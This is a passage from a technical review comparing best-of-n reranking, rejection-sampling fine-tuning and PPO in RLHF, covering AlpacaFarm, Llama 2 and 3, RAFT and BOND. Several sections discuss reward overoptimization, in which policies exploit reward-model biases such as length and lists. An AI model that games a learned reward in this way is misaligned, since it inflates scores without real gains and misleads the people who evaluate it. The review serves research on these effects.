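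Inconsistent judges limit how high ρ can be. A crowdworker agreed with the majority vote of three others only 66% of the time. At that level of agreement, results for identical answers judged by different workers would correlate at only about 0.2 to 0.3. PPO's answers weren't identical to best-of-n's, so a paired analysis would probably leave the human lead at two standard errors or slightly less. In simulation, the lead would need a correlation of 0.87, which is too high for judges that departed from their own majority vote 26% of the time. Neither calculation accounts for randomness in training, and another PPO run with a different seed might have scored a point or two higher or lower.

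### Which n, which checkpoint and which temperature

Dubois and colleagues gave n = 1,024 as their default for best-of-n, but the human win rate of 50.7% almost certainly belongs to best-of-16. A separate table of human win rates lists best-of-16 at 51% and PPO at 55%, and they describe best-of-16 as the best human-trained method other than PPO. In the appendix, they report that the best n is around 16, and their list of answer lengths for the human run includes best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-128 but not best-of-1024. The simulated win rate of 45.0% could be for either n = 16 or n = 1,024. People therefore apparently compared PPO with a reranker close to its best, whereas one using n = 1,024 would have been far past its peak.

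PPO trained for 390 steps but performed best after 40 to 80. In the human run, the list of lengths shows checkpoints at 40, 80 and 200 steps, so each method seems to have had three settings, with the best one reported. If the team chose the best setting using the test instructions, both results are inflated. The best of three equally good settings, each measured with an error of 1.75 points, would score about 1.5 points too high on average if the errors are independent. Most of this inflation should cancel when comparing PPO with best-of-n, but it would still exaggerate how far both improved on the starting model, which had only one setting.

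The team sampled best-of-n's candidates at temperature 1.0, because more variety helped, and every other system's answers at 0.7. The answers that annotators compared also came from the starting model at 1.0, so the reward model had been trained on the same kind of answers it ranked for best-of-n. Nakano and colleagues had suspected that a similar match helped reranking in WebGPT, but here best-of-n trailed despite it.

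The PPO implementation was sound. It normalized the advantages and used batches of 512, two of the three features that Xu and colleagues later found important, and it initialized the value network from the reward model's weights. With human labels, PPO beat its starting model by 10.8 points, more than four standard errors. The KL coefficient was 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones, and Dubois and colleagues linked such differences to the scale of the rewards. They also warned that their tuning was limited, with at least three runs per method.

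PPO reached its peak in less than two hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. On the same machine, best-of-16 took about four hours for 20,000 instructions, or 80,000 answers an hour. At that rate, two hours would produce 160,000 answers. Best-of-16 writes 15 more answers per question than PPO, so it would produce that many extra answers after about 10,700 questions. Leaving out the tuning runs, PPO would have used less compute overall after at most about 11,000 questions, and its answers were apparently no worse. The published results don't include reranking of the PPO model's own answers, so they can't show whether the gains from the two methods would have added up.

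### One consistent annotator

In a further experiment, Dubois and colleagues used a single GPT-4 prompt at temperature zero as both annotator and judge. Its labels matched the human majority 65% of the time, about as often as one person's did. With these labels, win rates kept rising as best-of-n drew more answers or PPO trained for longer, and best-of-1024 did much better than PPO. With human labels and the noisy simulated ones, win rates had risen and then fallen.

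The annotators differed mainly in consistency. The team measured how often a new judgment disagreed with the majority of three others from the same source. GPT-4 disagreed 10% of the time, the 13 simulated annotators 26%, people 35%, and the simulated annotators with randomly flipped labels 43%. Further best-of-n tests showed that the random flips caused most of the overoptimization. Without them, the win rate kept rising with n, even when all 13 simulated annotators supplied labels.

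Randomly flipping a quarter of the labels doesn't, on average, change which answer most of them favor. If 90% of the original labels favor an answer, 70% still do after the flips. A reward model with unlimited data could still learn the right order, but with only 10,000 comparisons the lost information matters a great deal. When a fraction f of labels is flipped, each label carries at most (1 − 2f)² as much information about the difference between two rewards, which is a quarter for f = 0.25. The 10,000 noisy comparisons therefore carried no more information than 2,500 clean ones. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, though their setup was different.

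The noise does the most damage on rare kinds of answer. Suppose one kind appears in only three training comparisons and should lose all of them. With a quarter of the labels flipped at random, it has a 16% chance of winning at least two, and the reward model may learn to overrate it. The risk is almost zero for a kind of answer that appears in 300 comparisons. Best-of-1024 is far more likely than best-of-4 to sample one of these rare, overrated answers.

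The reversal is weaker evidence for best-of-n than it looks. If quality never declines within the range tested, the method that researchers optimize harder tends to win, and choosing from 1,024 answers per question is heavy optimization. With noisy labels, quality peaked early under both methods, so the height of the peak mattered more, and PPO's was higher, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. GPT-4 was also judging systems trained on its own preferences. If the reward model had learned one of GPT-4's biases, GPT-4 would have rated answers that exploited that bias as better.

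In human evaluation, a PPO model trained on GPT-4's labels had a 50% win rate. PPO trained on the noisy simulated labels reached 43%, no better than the starting model's 44%. Training on the noisy labels more closely resembled training on human labels, but GPT-4's consistent labels produced a better assistant.

Noise may also have caused the overoptimization in the human run, but this is less certain. The team tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the simulator's labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced overoptimization. The simulated and human curves therefore look alike partly because of that choice. People were also more consistent than the simulator whose labels led to overoptimization and less consistent than the one whose labels didn't, so their inconsistency may not have been enough to cause it alone. Biases that the annotators shared, such as a preference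 for longer answers, could have contributed.

Label noise may account for part of the disagreement with WebGPT. WebGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, whereas AlpacaFarm's figures imply that two crowdworkers would agree on only 62% to 66% of comparisons. WebGPT also trained much larger reward models on about 16,000 comparisons. Better rewards would let best-of-n benefit from 64 answers, whereas AlpacaFarm's best-of-n stopped improving at around 16. But by a rough estimate, reranking four answers per question would have matched PPO in WebGPT. AlpacaFarm's reranker chose from more than four and still trailed PPO, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

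### What expert iteration lost

For expert iteration, the team used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 answers to each of the 20,000 unlabeled instructions, then fine-tuned the starting model on those answers. With human labels, the fine-tuned model was 5.0 ± 2.5 points behind best-of-n and 1.4 ± 2.4 ahead of the starting model. In simulation, it was 3.1 ± 2.4 points behind best-of-n and 5.2 ± 2.4 ahead of the starting model. Fine-tuning kept about a fifth of best-of-n's gain in the human run and three fifths in simulation, but the errors are large enough that the true shares could be equal.

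It also took longer to train. Sampling took about four hours and fine-tuning up to another hour, compared with less than two hours for PPO.

A likely reason for the shortfall is that fine-tuning can teach only what the selected answers have in common. If the winners tend to be longer or to explain more, the model learns to write that way. If one attempt out of sixteen happened to get a date right, the model learns little that will help with the next date. Best-of-n can still pick the lucky attempt when a new question arrives. The answer lengths fit this account. The fine-tuned model averaged 458 characters, which is 63% of the way from the starting model's 278 to best-of-16's 565, but in the human run it gained far less than 63% of the preference. (The appendix gives 458.3 for both runs, so one of the figures may be a copying error.)

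Expert iteration also discards the fifteen losing answers, while PPO learns from both good and poor ones. Dubois and colleagues thought the shortfall suggested why a more complex algorithm such as PPO might be worth using. They reported only one round of sampling and fine-tuning, and other researchers later tried more elaborate ways of training a model to imitate best-of-n.

### Longer answers

The main text of the AlpacaFarm paper gives average lengths of 278 characters for the starting model, 570 characters for best-of-16 and "637 tokens" for PPO. The last unit is wrong. The models had learned to write fewer than 300 tokens, and the appendix lists the same figure as 637.7 characters. Both larger numbers come from the simulated run, and 637.7 belongs to a PPO checkpoint at 20 steps, although the paper elsewhere calls the 40-step checkpoint the best. The figures for the human run appear in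 the appendix:

| System, human run | Average length (characters) | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 278 | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the preferred answers | 371 | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuned on all 52,000 demonstrations | 383 | 40.7% |
| Expert iteration | 458 | 45.7% |
| Best-of-16 | 565 | 50.7% |
| PPO, 80 or 40 steps | 624 or 683 | 55.1% |
| LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning | 950 | 6.5% |

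Human annotators chose the longer answer 62% of the time, and simulated annotators 64%. Best-of-16 and PPO both at least doubled the length of the starting model's answers, so some of their gain over it probably came from length. Length alone clearly wasn't enough to win, though. Two of the fine-tuned models wrote answers about a third longer than the starting model's and did worse, and untuned LLaMA wrote the longest answers and nearly always lost.

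Answer length is less likely to explain PPO's lead over best-of-n. Best-of-128 answers averaged 680 characters in the human run, about as long as those from either PPO checkpoint, yet best-of-128's win rate was no higher than best-of-16's. If length explained PPO's lead, best-of-128 should have caught up. This comparison doesn't rule out length, because it relies on averages and on win rates with errors of nearly two points. A regression like the one Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries would be a better test.

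Longer answers also gave the models more room for mistakes. When asked who made Berlin, the starting model replied that the German people had. The PPO model trained on human labels gave a short history of the city and wrongly called Otto von Bismarck its mayor. In a blog post, Stanford CRFM's *AlpacaFarm* (2023), the same team acknowledged that nobody knew how much of the improvement came from style and how much from accuracy.

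In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7B models with PPO on three sets of preferences: WebGPT's comparisons, votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and synthetic dialogues. For WebGPT and the dialogues they used AlpacaFarm's starting model, and AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators judged the results. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers into 20-token length bands and measured how much the reward had risen within each band.

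On WebGPT questions, only 2% of the gain in reward occurred within length bands, compared with 27% for the dialogues and 53% for Stack Exchange, where the starting answers were already close to the length limit. The 2% estimate is shaky because PPO had raised the average length from 100 tokens to 230, leaving few bands with answers from both models. With a stronger KL penalty, the answer lengths overlapped more with the starting model's, and the share was 15%.

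The reward models had learned little from WebGPT's data besides a preference for longer answers. Their scores correlated with length at 0.72, and they predicted the human choice 61.5% of the time. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer answers didn't win more often than shorter ones, accuracy fell to 52.6%. These were 7B models, so the results don't show how well OpenAI's 175B reward model had judged content.

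Next, the researchers replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length and peaked at a chosen target. They also tried returning the longest of eight answers from the starting model, which is best-of-8 with length as the reward. The table shows simulated win rates against the starting model and average lengths in tokens.

| Preference data | PPO, learned reward | PPO, length reward | Longest of eight |
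|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack Exchange | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| Dialogues | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

PPO did as well with the length reward as with the learned one, which reflects poorly on the learned rewards. Reranking by length did much worse than PPO on two of the three datasets, even though its answers were longer. PPO must therefore have changed something besides length, although the reward measured nothing else. Singhal and colleagues suggested that the KL penalty had steered the model away from repetition and towards more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on the dialogues. Training may also have made the answers less random, which Nakano and colleagues had noticed can improve single answers. Either effect could give PPO a lead over best-of-n even if PPO used the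 reward no better.

PPO can also take a bias towards length further than reranking, which can't return anything longer than the longest answer it samples. On WebGPT questions, most of the extra length was unnecessary. When the researchers rescaled the rewards during training, the average length of PPO's answers fell from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges still chose the shorter answers 49% of the time when they directly compared them with the longer ones.

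Yann Dubois later worked on a length correction for automatic judges, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the method as similar to the length correction that Stiennon and colleagues used, but with a separate regression for each model that also takes the instruction into account. It raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark from the AlpacaFarm group, and the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. The correction changes the score but not the answers. The Interconnects newsletter's *RLHF roundup* described some PPO models that did well on the corrected measure as still "extremely yappy".

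Reinforcement learning still lengthens answers when nothing prevents it. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO with a learned reward doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open Alibaba model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a benchmark of difficult user requests. A length-aware version raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, and the paper reports gains at least as large as those of ordinary GRPO. A comparison of best-of-n with reinforcement learning without a length correction therefore partly measures how much the judge favors long answers.

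Checking the reward model before training may not be enough. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a paper on a Chinese reasoning model, found that tests and corrections before training often failed to prevent length bias during reinforcement learning. The developers monitored length throughout training and recalibrated the reward model when the policy began to exploit it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between length and reward in models whose training was meant to remove length bias. The paper's correction lowered none of the four correlations reported and significantly raised one. Some correlation is legitimate, since a longer answer can be more informative.

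Removing the preference for length can also strengthen another bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several superficial features at once, so correcting for one redirects optimization towards the others. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers also favored lists, preferring answers that contained them 69% of the time, a stronger tendency than their preference for length. Correcting for length alone would leave much of the preference for lists in place.

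## Llama 2 and Llama 3, 2023–2024

Dubois and colleagues ran one round of sampling and fine-tuning, which kept only part of best-of-n's gain. The same year, Meta trained the chat versions of Llama 2 with several rounds of this rejection-sampling fine-tuning and added PPO near the end. It used both methods on a 70B assistant, with far more preference data than any earlier experiment. But Meta was developing a product and never compared the two methods head to head.

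### Five versions of one assistant

Meta collected 27,540 demonstrations for the starting model and then switched its annotators to comparing answers. An annotator wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and rated how much better the chosen answer was, on a four-level scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". The annotators produced 1,418,091 comparisons in fourteen weekly batches, about 22 times as many as the summarization project had used.

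The team trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It changed the usual loss to use the four levels:

−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) − m),

where the margin m is larger for clearer preferences. A lead of exactly m now costs as much as a tie did under the ordinary loss, so the reward model learns to separate clearly different answers by more points.

Meta trained five successive versions of the assistant as the data accumulated. In each round, the latest 70B model generated K answers to every prompt, the best reward model available at the time scored them, and the team fine-tuned on the top-scoring answers. A reader who had corresponded with Meta's researchers said in a comment on an article by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka that the sampling was "offline", meaning the model generated all of a round's answers before any fine-tuning began.

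| Version | Training method | Source of the selected answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The preceding model only |
| 4 | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | All earlier versions |
| 5 | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, then PPO | All earlier versions |

PPO started from version 5's rejection-sampled checkpoint and ran for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 answers each, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 answers. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the 70B model, so its run lasted about 18 to 37 hours. For rejection sampling, *Llama 2* charts rewards for up to 100 answers per prompt but doesn't give the number Meta sampled per prompt in training, so the two methods' compute can't be compared. Such gaps were common, and Lambert observed in an earlier edition of his online textbook, the *RLHF Book*, that rejection sampling had no canonical implementation or documentation.

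PPO's reward combined the two reward models. It was the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as potentially unsafe or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.80 would therefore get 0.80 if its safety score was 0.16, but 0.14 if its safety score was 0.14. On Meta's test data, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. Meta converted the combined scores to log-odds and whitened them, the rescaling step that had shortened summaries in Huang's replication. For rejection sampling, the paper mentions only "the best reward model", so the two methods may not have optimized quite the same reward.

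### How repeated rounds add depth

A single round of rejection sampling has breadth but lacks what *Llama 2* calls PPO's depth, because all its answers come from one fixed model. Repeating the rounds adds depth, and a simplified calculation suggests how much. Suppose that fine-tuning exactly reproduces the distribution of selected answers and that the reward model never changes. With K = 10 answers per prompt in each round, an ordinary answer after one round would rank as high with the reward model as the best of 10 from the starting model. The best of 10 such answers in the second round would match the best of 100 from the starting model, and after m rounds the assistant would match best-of-Kᵐ. Four rounds would match best-of-10,000 while sampling only 40 answers per prompt, and would move the model up to 8.2 nats of KL divergence from its starting point, compared with 1.4 nats after the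 first round.

Meta's rounds must have achieved less than this, because fine-tuning copies the results of selection imperfectly, as it did in AlpacaFarm. By the same calculation, four modest rounds against one fixed reward model could cause the kind of overoptimization that Gao and colleagues found at very large n. Meta's reward models changed between rounds, which reduced that risk but also means that the powers of K don't strictly apply.

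PPO also trains on slightly outdated answers. In each iteration of Meta's runs, one model generated 512 answers, which were then used for eight weight updates in groups of 64, so all but the first update used answers from an earlier version of the model. The difference between the two methods was therefore partly one of degree, since PPO updated the model that generated its answers hundreds of times, while rejection sampling did so once per version. Meta did not run a controlled comparison of fresh and fixed samples, but other researchers have since done so.

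### What else changed between versions

Meta used only the 70B model to generate answers for rejection sampling, then trained the smaller models, down to 7B, on the answers the reward model selected as the best of K. A 7B model could improve this way because of the selection or because a model ten times its size had written the answers. Fine-tuning it on randomly chosen 70B answers would separate the two effects, but Meta left the analysis of this distillation for future work. PPO trains a model on its own answers, so a direct comparison of the two methods at 7B would also have been affected by the difference in who wrote the answers.

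Version 3, trained only on version 2's answers, was better overall than earlier versions but worse at writing rhyming lines in poems. Each new version apparently started from the base model again, so it could inherit earlier versions' skills only through their sampled answers. If the reward model gave little weight to rhyme, selection would preserve good rhymes only by chance. From version 4 onwards, Meta included top-scoring answers from all earlier versions in the training data. The team reported considerable improvement and no further sign of the problem, but published no figures.

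That repair makes it hard to tell what caused version 4's progress. Version 4 had another round of selection, a better pool of answers and newer reward models. After version 3, Meta had also applied Ghost Attention, a fine-tuning method that helps a model keep following an instruction, such as "act as Napoleon", throughout a conversation. Any rise from version 3 to version 4 on a chart is the combined effect of all these changes.

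Meta collected fresh comparisons before each round, which kept the reward model's training data close to the answers of the rejection-sampled versions. *Llama 2* doesn't report whether annotators compared any PPO answers before the version 5 run. If they compared few or none, PPO may have had the same disadvantage that Nakano and colleagues suspected in WebGPT.

Later rounds had more data to learn from, but new comparisons also became less informative. As the assistant improved, annotators more often rated one answer only "negligibly better" than the other. On such pairs, the final helpfulness model agreed with the annotator only 54.7% of the time, compared with 80.7% when one answer was significantly better.

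Meta's researchers also had to raise the sampling temperature after RLHF. To measure the effect of temperature, they sampled 25 answers to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, and checked how much the answers to each prompt overlapped. Creative answers still varied more as the temperature rose, much as they had in the supervised model, but factual answers stayed nearly the same even at high temperatures.

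This uneven loss of variety affects how much reranking can help after RLHF. If 25 answers to a factual question all name the same city, reranking cannot change the answer, and raising the temperature hardly helps. Reranking should remain more useful for creative requests. The pattern rests on twenty prompts, too few to settle the matter, but it fits GopherCite's results, where combining reinforcement learning with reranking helped on questions that needed an explanation but not on those with short factual answers.

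### Version 5 with and without PPO

The nearest thing to a matched test is a pair of points in a chart of win rates against ChatGPT. One is version 5 after rejection sampling, and the other is version 5 after PPO as well. The two share a base model, a stock of selected answers and a set of test prompts, so they isolate PPO better than any comparison between successive versions. One panel uses Meta's own reward models as judges and the other uses GPT-4. The text that accompanies the chart gives no separate win rates for the pair under either judge, and it doesn't discuss the gap between them. It does give some results for the series as a whole:

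| Judge | Test prompts | Result against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's reward models | 1,586 safety, 584 helpfulness | Above 50% on both measures after version 3 |
| GPT-4 | The same | Above 60% for the latest version |
| People | More than 4,000, helpfulness only | 36% wins, 31.5% ties |

Meta's researchers warned that their reward models might favor their own assistant, and its win rates were indeed lower when GPT-4 judged. The win rates were lower still with human raters, who preferred the 70B model in 52.6% of comparisons, excluding ties, though they judged a different set of prompts.

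A judge related to the training reward can show whether the optimization worked. If PPO had failed to raise the win rate under Meta's reward models, something would have been wrong with the run. A rise is much weaker evidence that the answers improved, because PPO trains a model to score higher on those reward models or closely related ones. The version with PPO has had all the optimization of the other version, plus another day or so, and should win under that judge even if people can see no difference. The same bias raises the scores of the rejection-sampled versions. A model that perfectly imitated best-of-10 sampling would beat the model that generated the samples 91% of the time under the reward model that chose the answers, whatever their real quality.

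Choosing among candidate models adds to the bias. In each round, Meta trained several candidates and first compared them by their scores from the latest reward models, reserving human evaluation for major versions. The top-scoring candidate would tend to be one that those reward models overrated.

Meta checked for overoptimization in two ways. Three annotators rated answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' scores agreed well with their ratings overall. Meta also scored its assistants with a more general reward model trained on public preference datasets, and saw no divergence from the in-house scores. These checks make severe overoptimization unlikely. But Meta had also trained its own reward models partly on public preference data, so the second check was only partly independent. Good average agreement with annotators also doesn't guarantee accurate scores on the answers that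 PPO reinforced.

Meta did not use GPT-4 in the training reward, and it randomly swapped the order of the answers to avoid favoring either position. A gain under GPT-4 would therefore be stronger evidence of improvement. But GPT-4's judgments were noisy. On pairs of answers from Meta's helpfulness comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators 58.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the helpfulness reward model. It could also share that reward model's biases, such as a preference for long answers.

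The number of prompts limits how small a difference either panel could detect. At a win rate near 60%, 584 prompts give a standard error of 2.0 points, so two versions would need to differ by almost six points on helpfulness for the gap to equal two standard errors of the difference. For safety, with 1,586 prompts, the threshold is about three and a half points. These thresholds assume independent errors. Both versions answered the same prompts, which would lower the thresholds, while discarding ties would raise them.

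Meta may have had better evidence. When it finished a new version, it sampled from both the new model and the previous one during the next week of annotation, so annotators compared the two on prompts they had just written. The paper presents this as a check against regressions that required no extra annotation, but reports no win rates from it. Outsiders couldn't easily make the comparison themselves, since Meta had given no sign that it would release its reward models or preference data, according to the Interconnects newsletter's post on *Llama 2*.

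Even a large, clean win for version 5 with PPO would show only that PPO improved a model that had already been through rejection sampling. It wouldn't show that PPO was the better use of the extra compute, since another round of rejection sampling might have helped as much. A controlled comparison would start with one checkpoint and one frozen reward model, train one copy with PPO and another with more rejection sampling, using the same amount of compute for each, and have people compare the answers. Meta's record is instead a development history, in which each stage carried over the benefits and mistakes of earlier ones and the team changed whatever seemed to need changing.

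Meta trained the first four versions of Llama 2-Chat with rejection-sampling fine-tuning and added PPO only in the fifth. By then, the assistant had already overtaken ChatGPT on Meta's own reward models. In the Llama 2 paper, Meta's researchers write that they distrusted reinforcement learning at first but came to find it "highly effective". That praise isn't specific to PPO, because they also counted rejection-sampling fine-tuning as a reinforcement learning algorithm.

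### Llama 3 without PPO

A year later Meta kept rejection sampling and dropped PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes several rounds of training. In each round, the model is fine-tuned on answers selected by a reward model, then trained with DPO, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO also teaches the model which answers to avoid, which fine-tuning on the selected answers alone does not. Because people can compare new answers before every round, later rounds can train on the updated model's answers without reinforcement learning.

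The paper's introduction explains the choice as a way to manage complexity, since more complex reinforcement learning algorithms "tend to be less stable and harder to scale". The same passage gives stability as the reason for using a standard dense model rather than a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network handles each token. These reasons concern the engineering of a 405B model and don't imply that PPO produces worse answers. The chapter on post-training adds that Meta had tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a test of how well models follow explicit instructions such as word limits. It gives no figures or PPO settings for this comparison.

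Meta's experience with Llama 2 supports the claim that PPO is hard to scale. PPO alternates between generating answers and updating weights. The team had split the 70B model's weights across many GPUs, which suited the updates but made generation about 20 times slower. Copying the full weights to every machine before each round of generation removed most of the slowdown. At two bytes per parameter, a 70B model needs 140 GB, which fits easily in the 640 GB of a machine with eight 80 GB GPUs, but a 405B model needs 810 GB and doesn't fit. Rejection sampling must also generate answers from the large model, but it can do so in one long run before training starts, on a system built for generation.

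PPO also needs more networks than DPO. It uses the assistant, a reference model, a reward model and a value network, and if all four have 405B parameters, their weights take up 3.2 terabytes. DPO needs only the assistant and the reference model. Because its answers are fixed, it can compute the reference model's probabilities in advance and then keep only the assistant in memory. Smaller reward and value networks would narrow the difference.

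The finding about quality is harder to assess. Xu and colleagues had reported three months earlier that PPO beat DPO in all their experiments once they included the right details, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* also found PPO ahead on the same data. Meta may have had a weaker PPO setup, or the ranking may change with larger models or on tests of following exact instructions. Meta compared PPO with DPO and used rejection sampling as part of its standard procedure, so the result doesn't show whether selecting answers could replace reinforcement learning.

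Llama 3's 405B model scored 88.6 on IFEval, against 85.6 for GPT-4o and 88.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which shows that a developer could build a competitive assistant without PPO. But the improvement from Llama 2 to Llama 3 doesn't measure the effect of dropping PPO, because Meta used almost 50 times as much pretraining compute for the 405B model as for the largest Llama 2 model. Meta also used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, so it was still hard to attribute the smaller models' gains to a particular method.

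Developers have since returned to reinforcement learning on a large scale, mostly for tasks whose answers a program can check. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert describes this as the newest of three parts of post-training, after supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences. Some of the engineering objections are weaker for these tasks. GRPO removes the value network, and a program that checks answers replaces the reward model, which leaves the same two networks that DPO uses. Training still requires computation to generate fresh answers.

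## Filtered fine-tuning against policy gradients, 2023–2026

From 2023 onwards, researchers outside Meta tested whether training on selected answers could replace reinforcement learning, a question on which Meta had published no test. These tests compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or filtered fine-tuning for short, with policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. Both train a model that writes one answer per question, so neither gains from extra inference compute.

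### RAFT against PPO

In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) ran filtered fine-tuning in many short rounds. In each round, the current model wrote K answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a learned reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and two passes of ordinary fine-tuning on those answers produced the next model. The starting model was LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on the preferred answers in a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. PPO began from the same model and used the same 3B reward model.

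The table gives average rewards. The last two rows come from reranking the starting model's answers. The RAFT and best-of-n rows use a sampling temperature of 1.0.

| System | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.77 |
| PPO, β = 0.1 | 2.08 |
| PPO, β = 0.05 | 2.16 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 2.14 |
| RAFT, K = 32 | 2.29 |
| Best-of-8 | 2.48 |
| Best-of-32 | 3.43 |

RAFT with 32 answers per prompt had the highest reward of the trained models, while RAFT with eight matched the better PPO run. Dong and colleagues also had seven people compare answers to 100 prompts without knowing which system wrote them. RAFT with K = 32 beat the β = 0.1 PPO model by 66 to 14, with 20 ties. Against the β = 0.05 model, which had nearly the same reward, it won 44 to 32. That margin is about 1.4 standard errors, so the human votes don't establish that RAFT was better than the best PPO run.

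The setup also put PPO at a disadvantage. PPO's four networks fit in the team's GPU memory only with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small add-on matrices. RAFT loads one network at a time, so it could update all the weights. The PPO search covered three KL coefficients and two learning rates. RAFT's answers were 22% longer than those of the β = 0.1 model, which probably won it some votes. Still, PPO clearly beat its starting model, so the implementation worked. RAFT did have a practical advantage in speed, finishing in five to seven hours, while the fastest PPO run took 8.7.

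The bottom rows of the table show that fine-tuning copied the selection imperfectly. With perfect copying, the model's ordinary answers would have scored 2.48 after one round at K = 8. After 15 to 18 rounds, they scored 2.14, about 80% of best-of-8's gain. At K = 32 the share was 57%. These shares are approximate, because sampling temperature strongly affects the reward of best-of-n and the final models may have used a different temperature. They also don't measure quality, since the same reward model picked the answers and scored the final models.

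In a side experiment, Dong and colleagues separated the effect of selecting answers from the effect of using a stronger model to generate them, which Meta had not done for its smaller Llama 2 models. They trained GPT-Neo, a weaker 2.7B model, once on its own selected answers and once on LLaMA's. Its reward rose from −1.23 to 0.21 with its own answers and to 0.74 with LLaMA's. Selecting from its own answers achieved about 73% of the larger gain, and the rest came from using the stronger model's answers.

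RAFT samples new answers from the updated model in each round. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, used the same procedure on a 3B model with a learned reward and found it "far more sample-efficient" than always sampling from the starting checkpoint. They gave no figures for that comparison, but later experiments with checkable answers suggest the same.

### Imitating best-of-n

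If fine-tuning on the winners copies best-of-n poorly, a better way of copying might do what PPO does without PPO's difficulties. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, a Google DeepMind project, began with the exact distribution to be copied. Let p(y) be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. When ties are rare, best-of-n returns y with probability

π_BoN(y) = n · π_SFT(y) · p(y)^(n−1).

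The ideal solution to PPO's problem is proportional to π_SFT(y) · e^(r(y)/β). If the reward is log p(y), where p(y) is the answer's percentile, and β = 1/(n − 1), the solution is proportional to π_SFT(y) · p(y)^(n−1), which is the best-of-n distribution. Reranking eight answers is therefore equivalent to solving PPO's problem exactly with this reward and β = 1/7.

Because this reward is logarithmic, avoiding terrible answers matters far more than turning a decent answer into an excellent one. An answer at the first percentile gets −4.6, a median answer −0.7 and the best possible answer 0. Sessa and colleagues conjectured that this asymmetry makes best-of-n harder to overoptimize than ordinary RLHF, but experiments by Gao and colleagues show that best-of-n can still be overoptimized at large n.

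Two objectives can train a model to approximate the best-of-n distribution. The first penalizes the model for giving too little probability to answers that best-of-n would return. Minimizing it amounts to supervised fine-tuning on best-of-n's answers, which is what RAFT does. This objective encourages the model to spread its probability widely enough to cover all those answers, which can leave a good deal of probability on mediocre ones. The second objective penalizes the model for writing answers that best-of-n would rarely return, and its gradient is a policy gradient.

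Sessa and colleagues tested the two objectives on XSum, a summarization task, with best-of-n at n = 8. Training only on the selected summaries produced a model whose summaries ranked lower than those from training with the policy gradient alone or with an equal mixture of the two objectives. The latter two methods did about equally well on this measure, and the mixture came closest overall to the best-of-n distribution.

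Their final algorithm, J-BOND, uses the equal mixture and repeatedly imitates the best of two answers from a slowly updated copy of the model. The effective n grows with each repetition, as it would with ideal rounds of rejection sampling. On Gemma 7B, an open Google model, J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, did with any of four KL penalties. This comparison used only the training reward and was made at equal KL, which Gao and colleagues had advised against for different methods. Google used J-BOND for the released Gemma 1.1 models, but half of its loss is a policy gradient, so its success doesn't show that training on selected answers is enough.

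### When a program checks the answer

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer by comparing the final number with a known solution or by running tests. Using this check instead of a reward model removes almost all of the reward model's error. More optimization cannot make a wrong final answer score well, although a lucky guess or faulty reasoning can still produce the right number. This largely eliminates the overoptimization that complicated every earlier comparison, so experiments can compare how well each method learns from the same correct signal.

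For such tasks, the two methods are closely related. In a policy-gradient update, each sampled answer y adds A(y) · ∇log π(y|x), where A(y) is a weight and ∇log π(y|x) is the change to the model that makes y more probable. If correct answers have weight 1 and wrong ones weight 0, the update is identical to a fine-tuning step on the correct answers, provided the current model has just generated them. The methods differ when filtered fine-tuning reuses old samples or when reinforcement learning gives wrong answers a negative weight.

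*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared versions that differ in these respects. Wei Xiong and Hanze Dong, who led the project, had also led the work on RAFT. The team trained two models on problems from a collection of about 860,000, sampling four answers to each of 1,024 problems per iteration. RAFT kept only the correct answers. A variant, RAFT++, added PPO's correction for answers written by a slightly older version of the model and its limit on how far an update can change the probability of a word. The team tuned every method. The table gives the average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

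| Method | Learns from wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
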